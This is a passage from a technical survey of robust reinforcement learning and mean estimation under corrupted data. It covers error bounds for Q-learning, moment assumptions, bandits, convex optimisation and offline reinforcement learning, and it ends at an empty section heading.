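The state term is linear in ε_S because a falsely reported next state must still be an existing state, and the values of existing states are bounded. The algorithm limits its reward estimates, which keeps every entry in the table between −B and B, where B is of order 1/(1−γ). Replacing a true next state with a false one therefore changes the next-state value by at most 2B. A share ε_S of false reports shifts the average by at most 2Bε_S, and accumulation over future steps multiplies this shift by up to 1/(1−γ). The algorithm also clips the next-state values to this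 range before averaging, but the clipping has no effect because they already lie within it.

The state term has a linear rate, but it can still exceed the reward term because it grows with the square of the effective horizon. If both corruption probabilities equal ε, this happens whenever the effective horizon exceeds 1/√ε. At ε = 1%, the two terms are equal for a horizon of 10. For a horizon of 100, the state term is 100 and the reward term is 10.

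The published lower bound covers only corrupted rewards, so it does not show whether the state term is necessary. A simple derivation suggests that the term is necessary when ε_S is small compared with 1−γ. Suppose a working machine earns exactly 1 a day and a broken one earns nothing from then on. In one world, the machine never breaks, but 1% of the records falsely show a breakdown. In the other, it breaks with probability 1/99 each day, and all false reports show it still working. In both worlds, a learner who receives an independent record for each state in every round sees breakdowns in 1% of the records for a working machine.

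At γ = 0.9, the machine is worth 10 in one world and 9.17 in the other, a gap of 0.83. With ε_S = 0.1%, the gap is 0.089. For small ε_S, the gap is close to γε_S/(1−γ)², so it is nearly proportional to ε_S. Every estimator is wrong by at least half the gap in at least one of the worlds.

This argument requires that the learner never finds out the true next state. In Maity and Mitra's model, the learner always observes its current state correctly, and their theorem assumes that this state is drawn independently at every step. In a single continuous run, the current state at the next step is the true successor, so the learner could wait one step and ignore the false report. This kind of state corruption therefore matters for separate records of transitions, such as a shuffled log.

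### What the learner has to know in advance

All three algorithms need information that a learner may not have:

| Algorithm | Corruption fraction | Visit frequencies | Mixing time | Bounds on reward mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-TD | yes | yes, through ω | yes | yes |
| Robust Async-Q | yes | yes | only for a continuous run | yes, but a variant does without |
| BR-Async-Q | yes, for rewards | yes | no, assumes independent samples | yes |

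The mixing time is roughly the number of steps after which the current state depends little on the starting state. It determines how heavily an algorithm must thin the data from a continuous run, and thinning again adds only noise. Maity and Mitra say that BR-Async-Q extends to continuous runs by similar means, but their theorem does not cover that case.

As when estimating a mean, the learner can use an upper bound on ε instead of its exact value. In principle, Jain and colleagues' method for combining estimates could remove the need for even that bound. The learner could run BR-Async-Q with several guesses for ε and, because the error bound applies to each entry of the table, intersect the resulting intervals entry by entry. It would still need to know the other quantities in the error bound.

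One can estimate λ from observed visit counts, but according to Maity and Mitra, there appear to be no finite-sample guarantees for algorithms that do this, even without corruption. They leave algorithms that don't require ε or λ as inputs to future work.

A variant of Robust Async-Q does not need to know the reward bounds. It replaces the unknown bound in the threshold with tᵖ, where t is the number of steps so far and p is a fixed whole number, because tᵖ eventually exceeds any constant. With p = 5, it passes 1,000 after four steps, long before the waiting period ends. The corruption term stays the same, and the noise term grows slightly.

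The guarantees also cover a narrower range of ε than the contamination model allows. The trimmed mean in both Q-learning algorithms requires ε below 1/24, or about 4%, to keep its cut-offs in order. The theorem behind Robust-TD requires at least four samples per group, which limits ε to about 2%.

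## Proofs under other assumptions about the clean data

The square root in σ√ε comes from the bound on the variance, which limits how far out rare values can lie. Other assumptions about the clean data let rare values lie farther out, which increases the unavoidable error, or keep them closer in, which reduces it, sometimes to zero. As before, dividing each error in a mean by 1−γ gives the corresponding error in a value function.

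### Bounds on other moments

The k-th moment of a distribution is the average of |X−μ| to the power k, where μ is the mean. Suppose it is at most sᵏ, so that for k = 2 the number s is the familiar σ. A value with probability ε at distance a contributes about εaᵏ to the k-th moment, so the bound allows a distance of up to about s·ε^(−1/k). The resulting shift in the mean is about

ε·a = s·ε^(1−1/k)

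An adversary can hide this shift as in the proof for a mean.

No other pair of distributions improves on this by more than a constant factor. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument carries over with Hölder's inequality, its generalisation to other powers. For two distributions at total variation distance η whose means differ by Δ, it gives

Δ ≤ η^(1−1/k)·(2s + Δ)

When η is small, Δ is therefore at most about 2s·η^(1−1/k). For s = 1 and ε = 1%, and up to constants, the rule gives:

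| Bounded moment (k) | Distance of the rare value | Unavoidable error | Cut in ε needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 0.215 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.032 | 22 times |
| every k, with the same s | 1 | 0.01 | 10 times |

The first row allows data with infinite variance. De Juan and Mazuelas proved that the median of means also reaches the best possible order of error in this case. It uses the same number of groups as for finite variance, so the statistician does not need to know which moments are finite. As k approaches 1, the exponent 1−1/k approaches zero. At k = 1, where the only assumption is a bound on the average distance from the mean, reducing ε does not reduce the order of the error.

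The last row covers bounded data. No value can lie farther than s from the mean, because a more distant one would violate the bound for some large k.

### Rewards in a known range

Suppose every true reward lies in a known interval of width B and the variance is at most σ². A value with probability ε can then lie at most B from the others, and the variance bound limits its distance to about σ/√ε. The adversary can therefore hide a shift of order

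min( σ√ε, Bε )

The trimmed mean achieves the first term of this formula, and clipping observations to the known interval before averaging them achieves the second. The two terms are equal at ε = σ²/B². Knowing the range gives the better guarantee when ε is smaller than this, and the variance bound gives the better guarantee when ε is larger.

Ratings from 1 to 5 have a range of width B = 4. If their standard deviation σ is at most 1, the terms σ√ε and Bε are equal at ε = 6.25%. With 1% corruption, σ√ε is 0.1 and Bε is 0.04, so the range helps. For insurance payments between 0 and 1,000 with a standard deviation of at most 10, the terms are equal at ε = 0.01%. With 1% corruption, σ√ε is 1 and Bε is 10, so the range is too wide to help.

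For Huber contamination and unlimited data, we can also work out the constants. Two distributions in the interval at total variation distance η have means at most ηB apart. The two-sided pair reaches this gap when its outliers lie at the ends of the interval, provided that the variance bound allows it. The minimax error is therefore exactly the smaller of

σ√(ε/(1−2ε)) and Bε/(2(1−ε))

For the ratings, this is 0.020, compared with 0.101 if the learner knew only the variance bound. For a value function with γ = 0.99, the corresponding values are 2.0 and 10.1. The extra factor of two in the second expression moves the exact crossover to about 4σ²/B² when ε is small.

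In Maity and Mitra's paper on batching, the bound for clipping is loose in small samples because its noise term is proportional to B instead of σ. For the insurance payments, clipping would need 10,000 times as many samples to bring this term down to the level that the trimmed mean guarantees. But clipping to a known range doesn't require knowing ε or σ.

A limited range makes the trimmed mean more accurate even when the learner does not know the range. Genuine values make up most of the data beyond each cut-off, so the cut-offs lie inside the true range. A fake can then move a clipped value by at most B, and clipping the genuine tails shifts the mean by at most B times their probability, which is a fixed multiple of ε. With enough data, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of the smaller term, although a learner who does not know B cannot state the better guarantee.

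A limited range also explains why the term for falsely reported next states is linear in ε. Binary preference labels have a range of 1, so corrupting them usually causes an error linear in ε too.

### Rewards without noise

For rewards without noise, the median is exactly right as long as true observations are in the majority, so the only risk is an unlucky sample. With n observations, the chance that at least half of them are fake is at most

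e^(−2n(½−ε)²)

For ε = 10% and n = 50, the bound is about one in ten million. For ε = 49%, it falls to 5% only at about 15,000 observations. Maity and Mitra conclude that after a waiting period, Q-learning with medians proceeds just as it would without corruption.

The assumption has to hold exactly. In the trading records from the proof for a mean, about 99% of the genuine entries are 0, but the median is still off by 0.101 because the remaining 1% are large. So even when a reward is nearly always the same, the estimate of its mean can have the full error of order σ√ε.

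### Normal data and thin tails

For normal data, the unavoidable error is of order ε. Changing the mean shifts the whole bell curve and so changes the probabilities near the centre, where most of the data lie. Two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means +m and −m have a total variation distance of about 0.8·m/σ when m is small. Huber's adversary can hide a distance of at most ε/(1−ε), which corresponds to an m of about 1.25σε. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved this lower bound, with √(π/2) as the constant. At ε = 1%, the error is 0.0127σ, about an eighth of the error under a variance bound alone.

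With unlimited data, the median reaches this limit exactly. If all the fakes lie above the mean, the median moves up to the point x at which

(1−ε)·Φ(x/σ) = ½

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. Solving for x gives the same m as the condition on the total variation distance. The lower bound applies even to a learner who knows σ, and the median does not use σ, so knowing the variance of normal data brings no advantage in one dimension.

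The order of the error changes slightly if the clean distribution must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, up to scale, but may otherwise have any shape. Diakonikolas and colleagues cut off the right tail of a standard normal distribution to get one clean distribution, and the left tail to get another. In each case, the adversary puts the missing tail back, so the observed data are exactly normal.

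At ε = 1%, the cut is at 2.33 standard deviations, and the values beyond it average 2.67. Removing them shifts the mean by about 0.01 × 2.67, so the true mean is −0.027 or +0.027. Both the average and the median of the observed data are zero, and the data show no sign of corruption. With a smaller ε the cut lies farther out, at a distance that grows like √log(1/ε), so the unavoidable error is of order

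σ·ε√log(1/ε)

The rule for moments gives a matching upper bound. For sub-Gaussian data, every moment is finite and s grows in proportion to √k, so the error is at most √k·ε^(1−1/k) for every k, up to constants. This bound is smallest at k = 2·log(1/ε), where it equals √(2e)·ε√log(1/ε), with log the natural logarithm. At ε = 1%, the best k is roughly 9 and the bound is about 0.05.

De Juan and Mazuelas compare how well familiar estimators adapt to these classes. The numbers in brackets are the orders at ε = 1%, without constants:

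| Clean data | Best possible | Trimmed mean | Median of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | √ε (0.1) | √ε (0.1) | √ε (0.1) |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) (0.021) | ε√log(1/ε) (0.021) | ε^(2/3) (0.046) |
| Normal | ε (0.01) | ε√log(1/ε) (0.021) | ε (0.01) |

The trimmed mean has a larger error than the median on normal data because the adversary can place its fakes at a cut-off, which is of order √log(1/ε) standard deviations from the centre. The median depends only on how many values lie on either side of it, so moving a fake farther out does not increase the error.

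The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off in group size. With m samples per group, the adversary can corrupt a fraction εm of the groups. The group averages have a standard deviation of σ/√m, so this moves their median by about εm × σ/√m = σε√m, which grows with m. If the clean data are skewed, the median of the group averages also differs from the mean by an amount of order σ/m, which shrinks as m grows. The two errors balance at m = ε^(−2/3), about 22 samples per group for ε = 1%, and both are then of order σε^(2/3). Symmetric data do not produce the second error, so the ordinary median, which is the case of one sample per group, can achieve order ε.

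In many dimensions, the logarithmic factor can also result from limited computing time. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a fast algorithm with an error of order ε for normal data when the adversary can add samples but not remove any. For an adversary who can do both, they report a hardness result by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart. It shows that algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages of chosen functions need a number of averages that grows faster than any polynomial to achieve an error of lower order than ε√log(1/ε). This obstacle does not exist in one dimension, where the median has an error of about 2.5σε against both additions and removals.

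### Symmetric data and known shapes

Normal data are easier because they are symmetric as well as thin-tailed. Prasadan and Neykov (2024), in *Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints*, proved that the logarithmic factor disappears for sub-Gaussian data if the noise around the mean has a known distribution or is known to be symmetric. Peng, Prasadan and Neykov (2026), in *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise*, extended the result to heavy-tailed data, replacing the sub-Gaussian assumption with finite variance. For such data, corruption causes an error of order σ√ε in general, but only σε if the noise is symmetric or has a known distribution.

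The adversary succeeds against a learner who has to allow for a skew in either direction. In the trading records, which have as many losses as gains, a learner who knows that genuine outliers are always gains can conclude that the losses are fake and the mean is 0.101. If the learner instead knows that the clean data are symmetric, it can conclude that their centre is 0.

A short derivation for a known shape shows that the adversary can hide only a shift of order ε. Suppose that moving the distribution by Δ changes it by a total variation distance of η. Moving it by Δ again adds at most another η, so after 1/(2η) moves the distance is still at most one half. But by Chebyshev's inequality, two copies of a distribution with variance σ² are more than one half apart once their means differ by more than 4σ. The total movement, Δ/(2η), is therefore at most 4σ, and

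Δ ≤ 8ση

When η is of order ε, the hidden shift is of order σε. The same argument also works for symmetric distributions of unknown shape, with mirror images in place of shifts.

Both papers also allow the learner to know something about the mean, for example that only five of its 1,000 coordinates are nonzero. Such knowledge can greatly reduce the sampling noise, but it does not reduce the order of the corruption error unless it confines the mean to a region smaller than that error. Both papers require the set of possible means to be "star-shaped", meaning that it contains the straight line from some central point to every other point in the set. Any such set contains a line segment at least a third as long as the set is wide, and the adversary can use the one-dimensional attack along that segment.

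The proofs show what is possible but don't provide a practical method. They use a tournament among candidate means, and Prasadan and Neykov describe their algorithm as computationally infeasible.

### When almost half the samples are corrupt

The orders in ε describe small corruption fractions. As ε approaches one half, the factor 1−2ε takes over, and the assumptions about the tails matter even more. For strong contamination, unlimited data and σ = 1, the unavoidable errors in one dimension are:

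| Corruption fraction (ε) | Bounded variance | Normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 49% | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| 49.9% | 22.3 | 3.1 |

The second column is √(2ε/(1−2ε)), and the third is the (½+ε)-quantile of the standard normal distribution. For noise-free rewards, the error stays zero until ε reaches one half.

The overlap between the two clean distributions explains the different growth. A strong adversary can merge them if they share a probability of at least 1−2ε. Every shared value is at least Δ/2 away from one of the two means, where Δ is the gap between them. So under at least one of the distributions, a probability of (1−2ε)/2 lies at least Δ/2 from its mean. A bound of sᵏ on the k-th moment then gives

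((1−2ε)/2)·(Δ/2)ᵏ ≤ sᵏ

and Δ is at most of order s/(1−2ε)^(1/k). With bounded variance, the error can grow like 1/√(1−2ε). With a bounded fourth moment, it grows only like the square root of that. Normal tails are thinner still, and the error grows like √log(1/(1−2ε)).

*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (Chen, Sridharan and Steurer, 2024) turns this idea into an algorithm for data with many coordinates. The algorithm searches for a data set that agrees with the observed one on a fraction 1−ε of the samples and has the permitted variance in every direction. Any such data set agrees with the clean one on at least a fraction 1−2ε of the samples, so their means are close by the overlap argument. Because searching directly would take too long, the algorithm writes the conditions as polynomial inequalities and solves a relaxed version of them, for which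 the proof of closeness still holds.

This is the first polynomial-time method with an error of order σ√(ε/(1−2ε)) for every ε below one half. Two earlier filters also worked over this range, but with errors of order σ√ε/(1−2ε) and σ√ε/(1−2ε)^(3/2). At ε = 49%, ignoring constants, the three expressions are 4.9σ, 35σ and 247σ. For normal data, Chen and colleagues also reach the optimal order, but the exponent in the running time grows as ε approaches one half.

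Heavy corruption also increases the sampling noise. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, determined the minimax error for normal data at every ε below one half. The corruption part of the squared error is of order σ²ε²·log(e/(1−2ε)). The noise part is what N(1−2ε) clean samples would give, where N is the actual sample size. With 10,000 samples and 49% corruption, the noise is that of 200 clean samples. This happens because the adversary can use each fake to cancel the evidence from one genuine sample, which leaves N minus twice the number of fakes. Peng and Neykov leave open the same question for sub-Gaussian and heavy-tailed data.

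### Samples with different corruption rates

So far, every sample has had the same chance of being corrupt. A data set that combines several sources may contain parts that are more reliable than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, studied the case in which the learner knows a separate corruption probability for each sample. For clean data within a distance r of zero, the smallest possible average squared error is of order

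r²·min over t of ( 1/N(t) + t² )

where N(t) is the number of samples with a corruption probability of at most t. A simple method reaches this order. It picks the best threshold t, discards all samples above it and averages the rest.

Suppose the learner has 100 samples that are certainly clean and 10,000 samples that each have a 5% probability of being corrupted. For r = 1 and ignoring constants, the clean samples alone give an error of √(1/100) = 0.1. Using all 10,100 samples gives an error of √(1/10,100 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.05, so the less reliable samples are worth keeping. If their corruption probability were 20%, the error with all samples would be about 0.2, and the learner should discard the 10,000 less reliable samples, which make up 99% of the data.

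The lower bound explains why the discarded samples would have been of little use. Suppose the clean data are flips of a coin that lands heads with probability either ½+δ or ½−δ, and the learner has to find out which. If a sample's corruption probability is above about 2δ, the adversary can make the sample look like a fair coin flip, and it then carries no information about the bias. Only the more reliable samples help, and there may be too few of them to detect a bias of this size.

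The same formula, with the standard deviation in place of r, holds for normal data in one dimension when there are enough fairly clean samples. In d dimensions, Chaudhuri and colleagues leave a gap of √d between their upper and lower bounds on the squared error. The learner needs only upper estimates of the corruption probabilities that are correct to within a constant factor.

Their results do not cover data with only a variance bound, but applying the trimmed mean to the samples below a threshold t gives an upper bound. The estimator's squared error is at most of order σ²(1/N(t) + t), with t in place of t². In the example with 5% corruption, using all samples now gives an error of about 0.22σ, while the 100 clean samples alone still give 0.1σ, so the other 10,000 samples, which were worth keeping for bounded data, are better left out.

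### Is the error "unavoidable"?

In their conference paper on Q-learning, Maity and Mitra call an error of order √ε "unavoidable". Their theorem supports this claim when the rewards are assumed only to have bounded variance. A learner with enough data can do better if the rewards lie in a known range, the noise is symmetric, or the rewards are noise-free.

One reason to assume only a finite variance is that real rewards can have heavy tails, which Maity and Mitra chose their model to allow for. A stronger reason is that a learner cannot confirm any further assumption from corrupted data. The assumptions that lower the error concern the rarest values, and an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data can add or imitate those values. In the example with the cut-off tails, the observed data are perfectly normal although the clean data are not. A learner who assumed the clean data were normal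 too would report a maximum error of 0.0127 when the actual error is 0.027. Wrong assumptions can cause errors even without an adversary. For example, the median of exponentially distributed rewards is 0.31σ below their mean.

However, the same objection applies to the variance bound, which corrupted data cannot confirm either. A more cautious learner who assumed only a bounded moment of order 1.5 would have to accept an error of order ε^(1/3). Finite variance is a convenient assumption, but the presence of corruption is no reason to prefer it to other moment bounds.

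Some restrictions on the clean data can be justified without looking at the data. A rating scale ends at 5, and a programmer who writes a reward function can know its largest and smallest values. In these cases an error of order √ε is avoidable, and ignoring the range makes the guarantee for the ratings at 1% corruption five times weaker than it needs to be.

A learner can use the trimmed mean without deciding how heavy the tails of the clean data are, because that assumption affects only the error the learner can guarantee in advance. As Lugosi and Mendelson point out, lighter tails improve how the error depends on the corruption fraction, and the trimmed mean benefits with the same settings. Without noise, it returns the exact reward. The main exception is symmetric data, where reaching order ε in general requires an estimator that uses the symmetry.

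## From wrong values to wrong decisions

An error in an estimated value is harmless as long as the best action still has the highest estimate. If false reports raise the estimates for all actions equally, for example, the learner's choice does not change. Corruption leads to bad decisions when it hides which of two actions is better.

### A safe action and an uncertain one

In the trading records with σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the true daily mean is either +m or −m, where m = σ√(ε/(1−2ε)) = 0.101. Suppose the owner decides each day whether to trade or to sit out for a certain payoff of 0. The wrong choice leaves the owner worse off by m per day on average, whether that means sitting out when the mean is +m or trading when it is −m.

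The records have the same distribution in both cases, so on any given day, any rule trades with the same probability p in both. Its average loss compared with the better choice is

(1−p)·m if the mean is +m, and p·m if the mean is −m

The two losses add up to m, so at least one of them is m/2 or more, about 0.05 a day. An owner who tosses a coin every morning loses exactly this much in either case, while a rule that never randomises loses the full m in one of them. Further trading produces more records but no information about which case is true. Over 10,000 days, the worse of the two total losses is therefore at least 505. (The owner must not see the true profits, for example in a bank balance.)

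With unlimited data and one fixed contaminating distribution, an adversary cannot force a loss larger than m/2. Suppose the data are consistent with any mean from −a to b. An owner who trades with probability b/(a+b) then loses at most ab/(a+b), which is at most m/2 because a + b is at most 2m.

If both actions are uncertain, the loss doubles. Action A may have a mean of +m and action B a mean of −m, or the other way around, and the adversary can make all four reward distributions look the same. Choosing the wrong action now loses 2m, and every rule loses at least m per step in one of the two cases.

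In a process with many states, the loss grows with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). With unlimited data on every state and action, the learner misjudges the value of any policy by at most m/(1−γ), so the policy that looks best is at most 2m/(1−γ) worse than the best one. For γ = 0.99, this upper bound is 20.2, and the example with two uncertain actions forces a loss of at least 10.1.

### Repeated choices between several actions

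A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem with a single state and several actions, called arms, whose reward distributions the learner does not know. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total true reward the learner loses by not always choosing the best arm. With clean data, good algorithms choose each inferior arm only about log T times in T rounds, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. Under Huber contamination, this is possible only if the best arm's mean is far enough above the means of the other arms.

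For normal rewards with a known variance and corruption of any size, Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, determined the threshold exactly. An adversary can make two arms look identical if their means differ by at most

2σ·Φ⁻¹( 1/(2(1−ε)) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is about 2.5σε for small ε, twice the unavoidable error in a normal mean. Above the threshold, an adversary can still slow the learner down. According to the paper's formula, at ε = 1% a gap of 0.1σ requires about 2.3 times as many trials of the inferior arm as with clean data, and a gap of 0.05σ nearly six times as many. Below 0.025σ, no number of trials is enough. The paper's algorithm, which compares medians, needs no more trials than this formula requires when T is large, for any ε below one half.

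As stated, the lower bound on the number of trials applies to algorithms that do well at every gap, and no such algorithm exists under corruption. A small change to the proof extends the bound to algorithms that do well only at gaps above the threshold. In the modified proof, the adversary must also disguise the best arm as one whose mean is lower by the threshold amount.

*Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) assumes only bounded variance, but its lower bound gives a threshold linear in ε, 2σε/√(1−2ε), because it uses rewards with two almost equally likely values about 2σ apart. The two-sided pair of distributions from the proof for a mean has rare, distant values instead. With that pair and the same variance, corruption can hide gaps of up to 2σ√(ε/(1−2ε)), which is ten times the linear threshold at ε = 1%.

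Their algorithm, HuberUCB, confirms that the threshold is of order σ√ε for such rewards. It estimates each mean with a method of Huber's that limits the influence of values farther than β from the centre. It then picks the arm with the highest sum of estimate and allowance for uncertainty. For small ε, its guarantee requires a gap of more than about

4σ²/β + 8βε

The first term comes from limiting genuine outliers, and the second from the corrupted samples. The sum is smallest at β = σ/√(2ε), where it equals 11.3σ√ε. If the rewards are symmetric, the first term disappears, β can stay at 4σ, and the required gap is of order σε.

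For σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the thresholds, with the small-ε approximations replaced by the full formulas, are:

| Clean rewards | Gap that an adversary can hide | Gap above which an algorithm provably succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, known variance | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Symmetric, bounded variance | at least 0.025 | 0.43 |
| Bounded variance | 0.20 | 1.19 |

Both algorithms start by trying every arm a set number of times, because a robust estimate from a few samples cannot reach very high confidence. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that this phase is necessary only for their proof, since a version without it had lower regret in their simulations.

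According to Basu and colleagues, *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) was the only earlier work with a fixed probability of corruption in every round. It assumed bounded corruption and sub-Gaussian clean rewards, so the construction with rare, distant rewards does not apply to it.

When the gap is below the threshold, the regret grows linearly in T. For rewards with a bounded k-th moment, the two-action argument and the rule for moments from the previous section give a loss of order s·ε^(1−1/k) per round. *On Private and Robust Bandits* (2023) proves a worst-case lower bound for k ≥ 2, with a separate term for the joint effect of contamination and heavy tails.

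In contextual bandits, the best arm also depends on features that the learner observes before each choice. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem with sub-Gaussian noise and any contamination rate below one half. For noise with heavier tails, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) notes that most work on linear contextual bandits does not consider corruption.

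### Choices on a continuous scale

Many decisions concern an amount rather than a choice between separate actions. In stochastic convex optimisation, the learner chooses a point w from a convex set of diameter D. Each sample provides a loss function, and the aim is to minimise the average loss, which is convex. The excess risk is the amount by which the average loss at the chosen point exceeds the minimum. Gao and colleagues assume strong contamination and gradients (slopes of the loss functions) with a variance of at most σ² in every direction. With n samples, d coordinates and failure probability τ, their algorithm has an excess risk of at most order

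Dσ·( √ε + √(d·log(1/τ)/n) )

up to logarithmic factors in the second term. They also prove a matching lower bound.

A reduction to estimating a mean shows why the corruption term is necessary. Suppose a trader chooses a position w between −D/2 and D/2, where a negative position gains when the price falls. If the return is x, the loss is −xw. If the mean return is +m, the best position is D/2, and position w has an excess risk of m(D/2 − w). If the mean return is −m, the excess risk is m(D/2 + w). These two excess risks add up to mD for every w, so at least one is mD/2 or more. Under strong contamination, m is σ√(2ε/(1−2ε)), so at ε = 1% the trader cannot guarantee an excess risk below 0.071Dσ. Holding no position achieves this bound in both cases, so the trader doesn't need to toss a coin.

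The matching upper bound relies on convexity. A convex function lies above its tangents, so moving from w to the best point lowers the average loss by at most the downward slope at w times the distance, which is at most D. The algorithm moves downhill until it finds no further improvement using its estimated gradient. If the gradient estimate is wrong by order σ√ε, the remaining excess risk is at most of order Dσ√ε.

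Estimating the gradient is harder than estimating a single mean, because the algorithm uses gradients at many points, and those points depend on the corrupted data. An earlier algorithm, SEVER, requires one set of samples that gives good gradients at every point. To guarantee this, it assumes that each individual loss function is smooth and that its gradient stays within a fixed distance of the average gradient. Gao and colleagues place a fine grid over the set of possible points and filter the gradients at the grid point nearest to the current position. This requires only the average loss to be smooth. About d/ε samples are enough to reduce the noise to the level of the corruption error, as for a mean with d coordinates.

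If the loss curves upwards around its minimum, a wrong estimate can do much less harm. Suppose a forecaster predicts w for a quantity x and incurs a loss of (w−x)²/2. The excess risk is then half the squared distance between w and the mean. An error of order σ√ε in the mean adds only order σ²ε to the risk, or about 0.01 in the worst case for σ = 1 and ε = 1%. The trader loses more because the loss in that example is linear, with its minimum at one end of the range.

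### Choosing a policy from a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must choose a policy from existing records, without trying any actions. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* covers episodes of H steps under strong contamination. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward noise is sub-Gaussian. The process is linear, meaning that mean rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. The tabular setting is the special case with a separate feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA for S states and A actions.

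The paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order

H·d·ε

The loss is the best policy's expected total reward per episode minus the chosen policy's. In the worst case, the bound holds with probability at least 1/4, even if the adversary changes only rewards and the learner decides beforehand how often each state and action should appear in the data.

The proof uses the tree from the discussion of value functions, in which the adversary erases the rewards of the least-recorded state-action pair. Take H = 100, 100 state-action pairs and ε = 0.1%, and ignore the few steps needed to reach a leaf. A familiar action gives a reward of 1 with probability 5% at each step. The rare action gives a reward of 1 with probability 10% in one version of the process and never gives a reward in the other. It accounts for at most 1% of the records, so its rewards appear in about 0.1% of them,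 and the adversary can erase them all. A learner loses about 5 per episode by choosing the familiar action in the first version or the rare action in the second. Randomising can reduce the worse of these two losses to 2.5 but no further.

The bound is linear in ε because the hidden rewards cannot grow as they become rarer. If the only constraint were a bound on variance, they could grow, and the adversary could force a loss of order Hσ√(dε), as long as dε stays well below one half.

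The factor d is unusual because the corruption error in estimating a mean does not grow with the number of coordinates. The paper's explanation is that a tabular learner must estimate SA separate mean rewards from one data set. Once d reaches 1/ε, the adversary can corrupt every record of one state-action pair, so no useful guarantee is possible.

The paper's algorithm works backwards from the last step and fits the value of each action by robust regression. Its guarantee depends on coverage, that is, on how well the data represent the states and actions that matter:

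| Coverage | Corruption term in the loss | Must the learner know ε? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | (σ+H)·H²·ε/ξ | no, if the regression method does not need it |
| Partial | ((σ+H)·H + H²√d)·√(dκε) | yes |

ξ measures how much data there is on the least-covered combination of features. In the tabular case, it is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair. Since ξ is at most 1/d, the guarantee under full coverage is at best of order H³dε for constant σ. This matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H².

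With partial coverage, some actions may not appear in the data. The algorithm then subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated value, which favors actions that appear often in the data. Its guarantee compares the chosen policy with any other policy that the data cover. The number κ measures this coverage. In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio of how often the comparison policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

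The √ε under partial coverage comes from the regression guarantee, which limits the average squared prediction error to order ε. The paper's lower bound is only linear in ε, and whether the √ε is necessary is listed there as an open problem.

In the tabular case, the following derivation suggests that a loss linear in ε is possible. Suppose a state-action pair makes up a fraction ν of the data. At most about a fraction ε/ν of its records are corrupt, which shifts its estimated value by order Hε/ν, up to a logarithmic factor for sub-Gaussian noise. The comparison policy visits this pair in at most a fraction κν of its steps, so the pair contributes at most order κHε to the loss per step. Summing over all pairs and steps gives a total loss of at most order H²·SA·κ·ε. It remains open whether a linear rate is also possible for general linear processes. If the rewards are only assumed to have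 bounded variance, the √ε is necessary even with two actions that appear equally often in the data, by the same argument as for the trading strategy.

### Why an offline learner must know ε

Suppose a data set has 1,000 records, 990 for action A and 10 for action B, with rewards of 0 or 1. The rewards for A average 0.5, and all ten rewards for B are 1. If the data are clean, B is almost certainly better, and any learner that finds the best action given enough clean data of this kind must choose it. But an adversary with ε = 1% could have changed all ten rewards for B from 0 to 1. In that case B's true mean reward could be 0, and the learner would lose 0.5 by choosing it. Collecting more data with the same proportions does not help, because the adversary can still change 1% of the records, which is enough to change every reward for B.

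*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* generalizes this example. It proves that for any ε up to one half, and any algorithm whose loss on clean data vanishes as the data set grows, there is a process in which corruption makes the algorithm lose at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4. This happens even though the data cover the better action well.

A learner who knows that ε is 1% can see that every record for B may be fake, and choose A. If B is really better, this choice loses 0.5, which is consistent with the guarantee for partial coverage. A policy that always chooses B has κ = 100, so κε = 1 and the guarantee relative to B is vacuous. A policy that always chooses A has κ ≈ 1.01, so the guarantee relative to A is much stronger.

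This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' method for estimating a mean without knowing ε. Their method ensures a small error when ε is small, but it does not give the learner a bound on that error. The learner needs such a bound to choose between A and B, because the estimate for B is higher but may be far less reliable. Similarly, Agrawal and colleagues proved that, for a single mean, no method can provide useful confidence intervals that remain valid as data accumulate unless it is given an upper bound on ε below one half.

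Under full coverage, the learner can choose the action with the highest estimate and needs no margin of error, because every estimate has an error of at most order ε/ξ. In the example, ξ is 1%, so ε/ξ is 1 and the guarantee is uninformative.

A learner who can still collect data can also limit the corruption by trying B as often as A. B then accounts for half of the records, so the adversary can corrupt at most a fraction of about 2ε of B's records. The paper cites an online algorithm that adapts to an unknown ε in this way, with a loss of order √(κε), but it must start with a policy that explores well enough.

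### Corruption measured by its total amount

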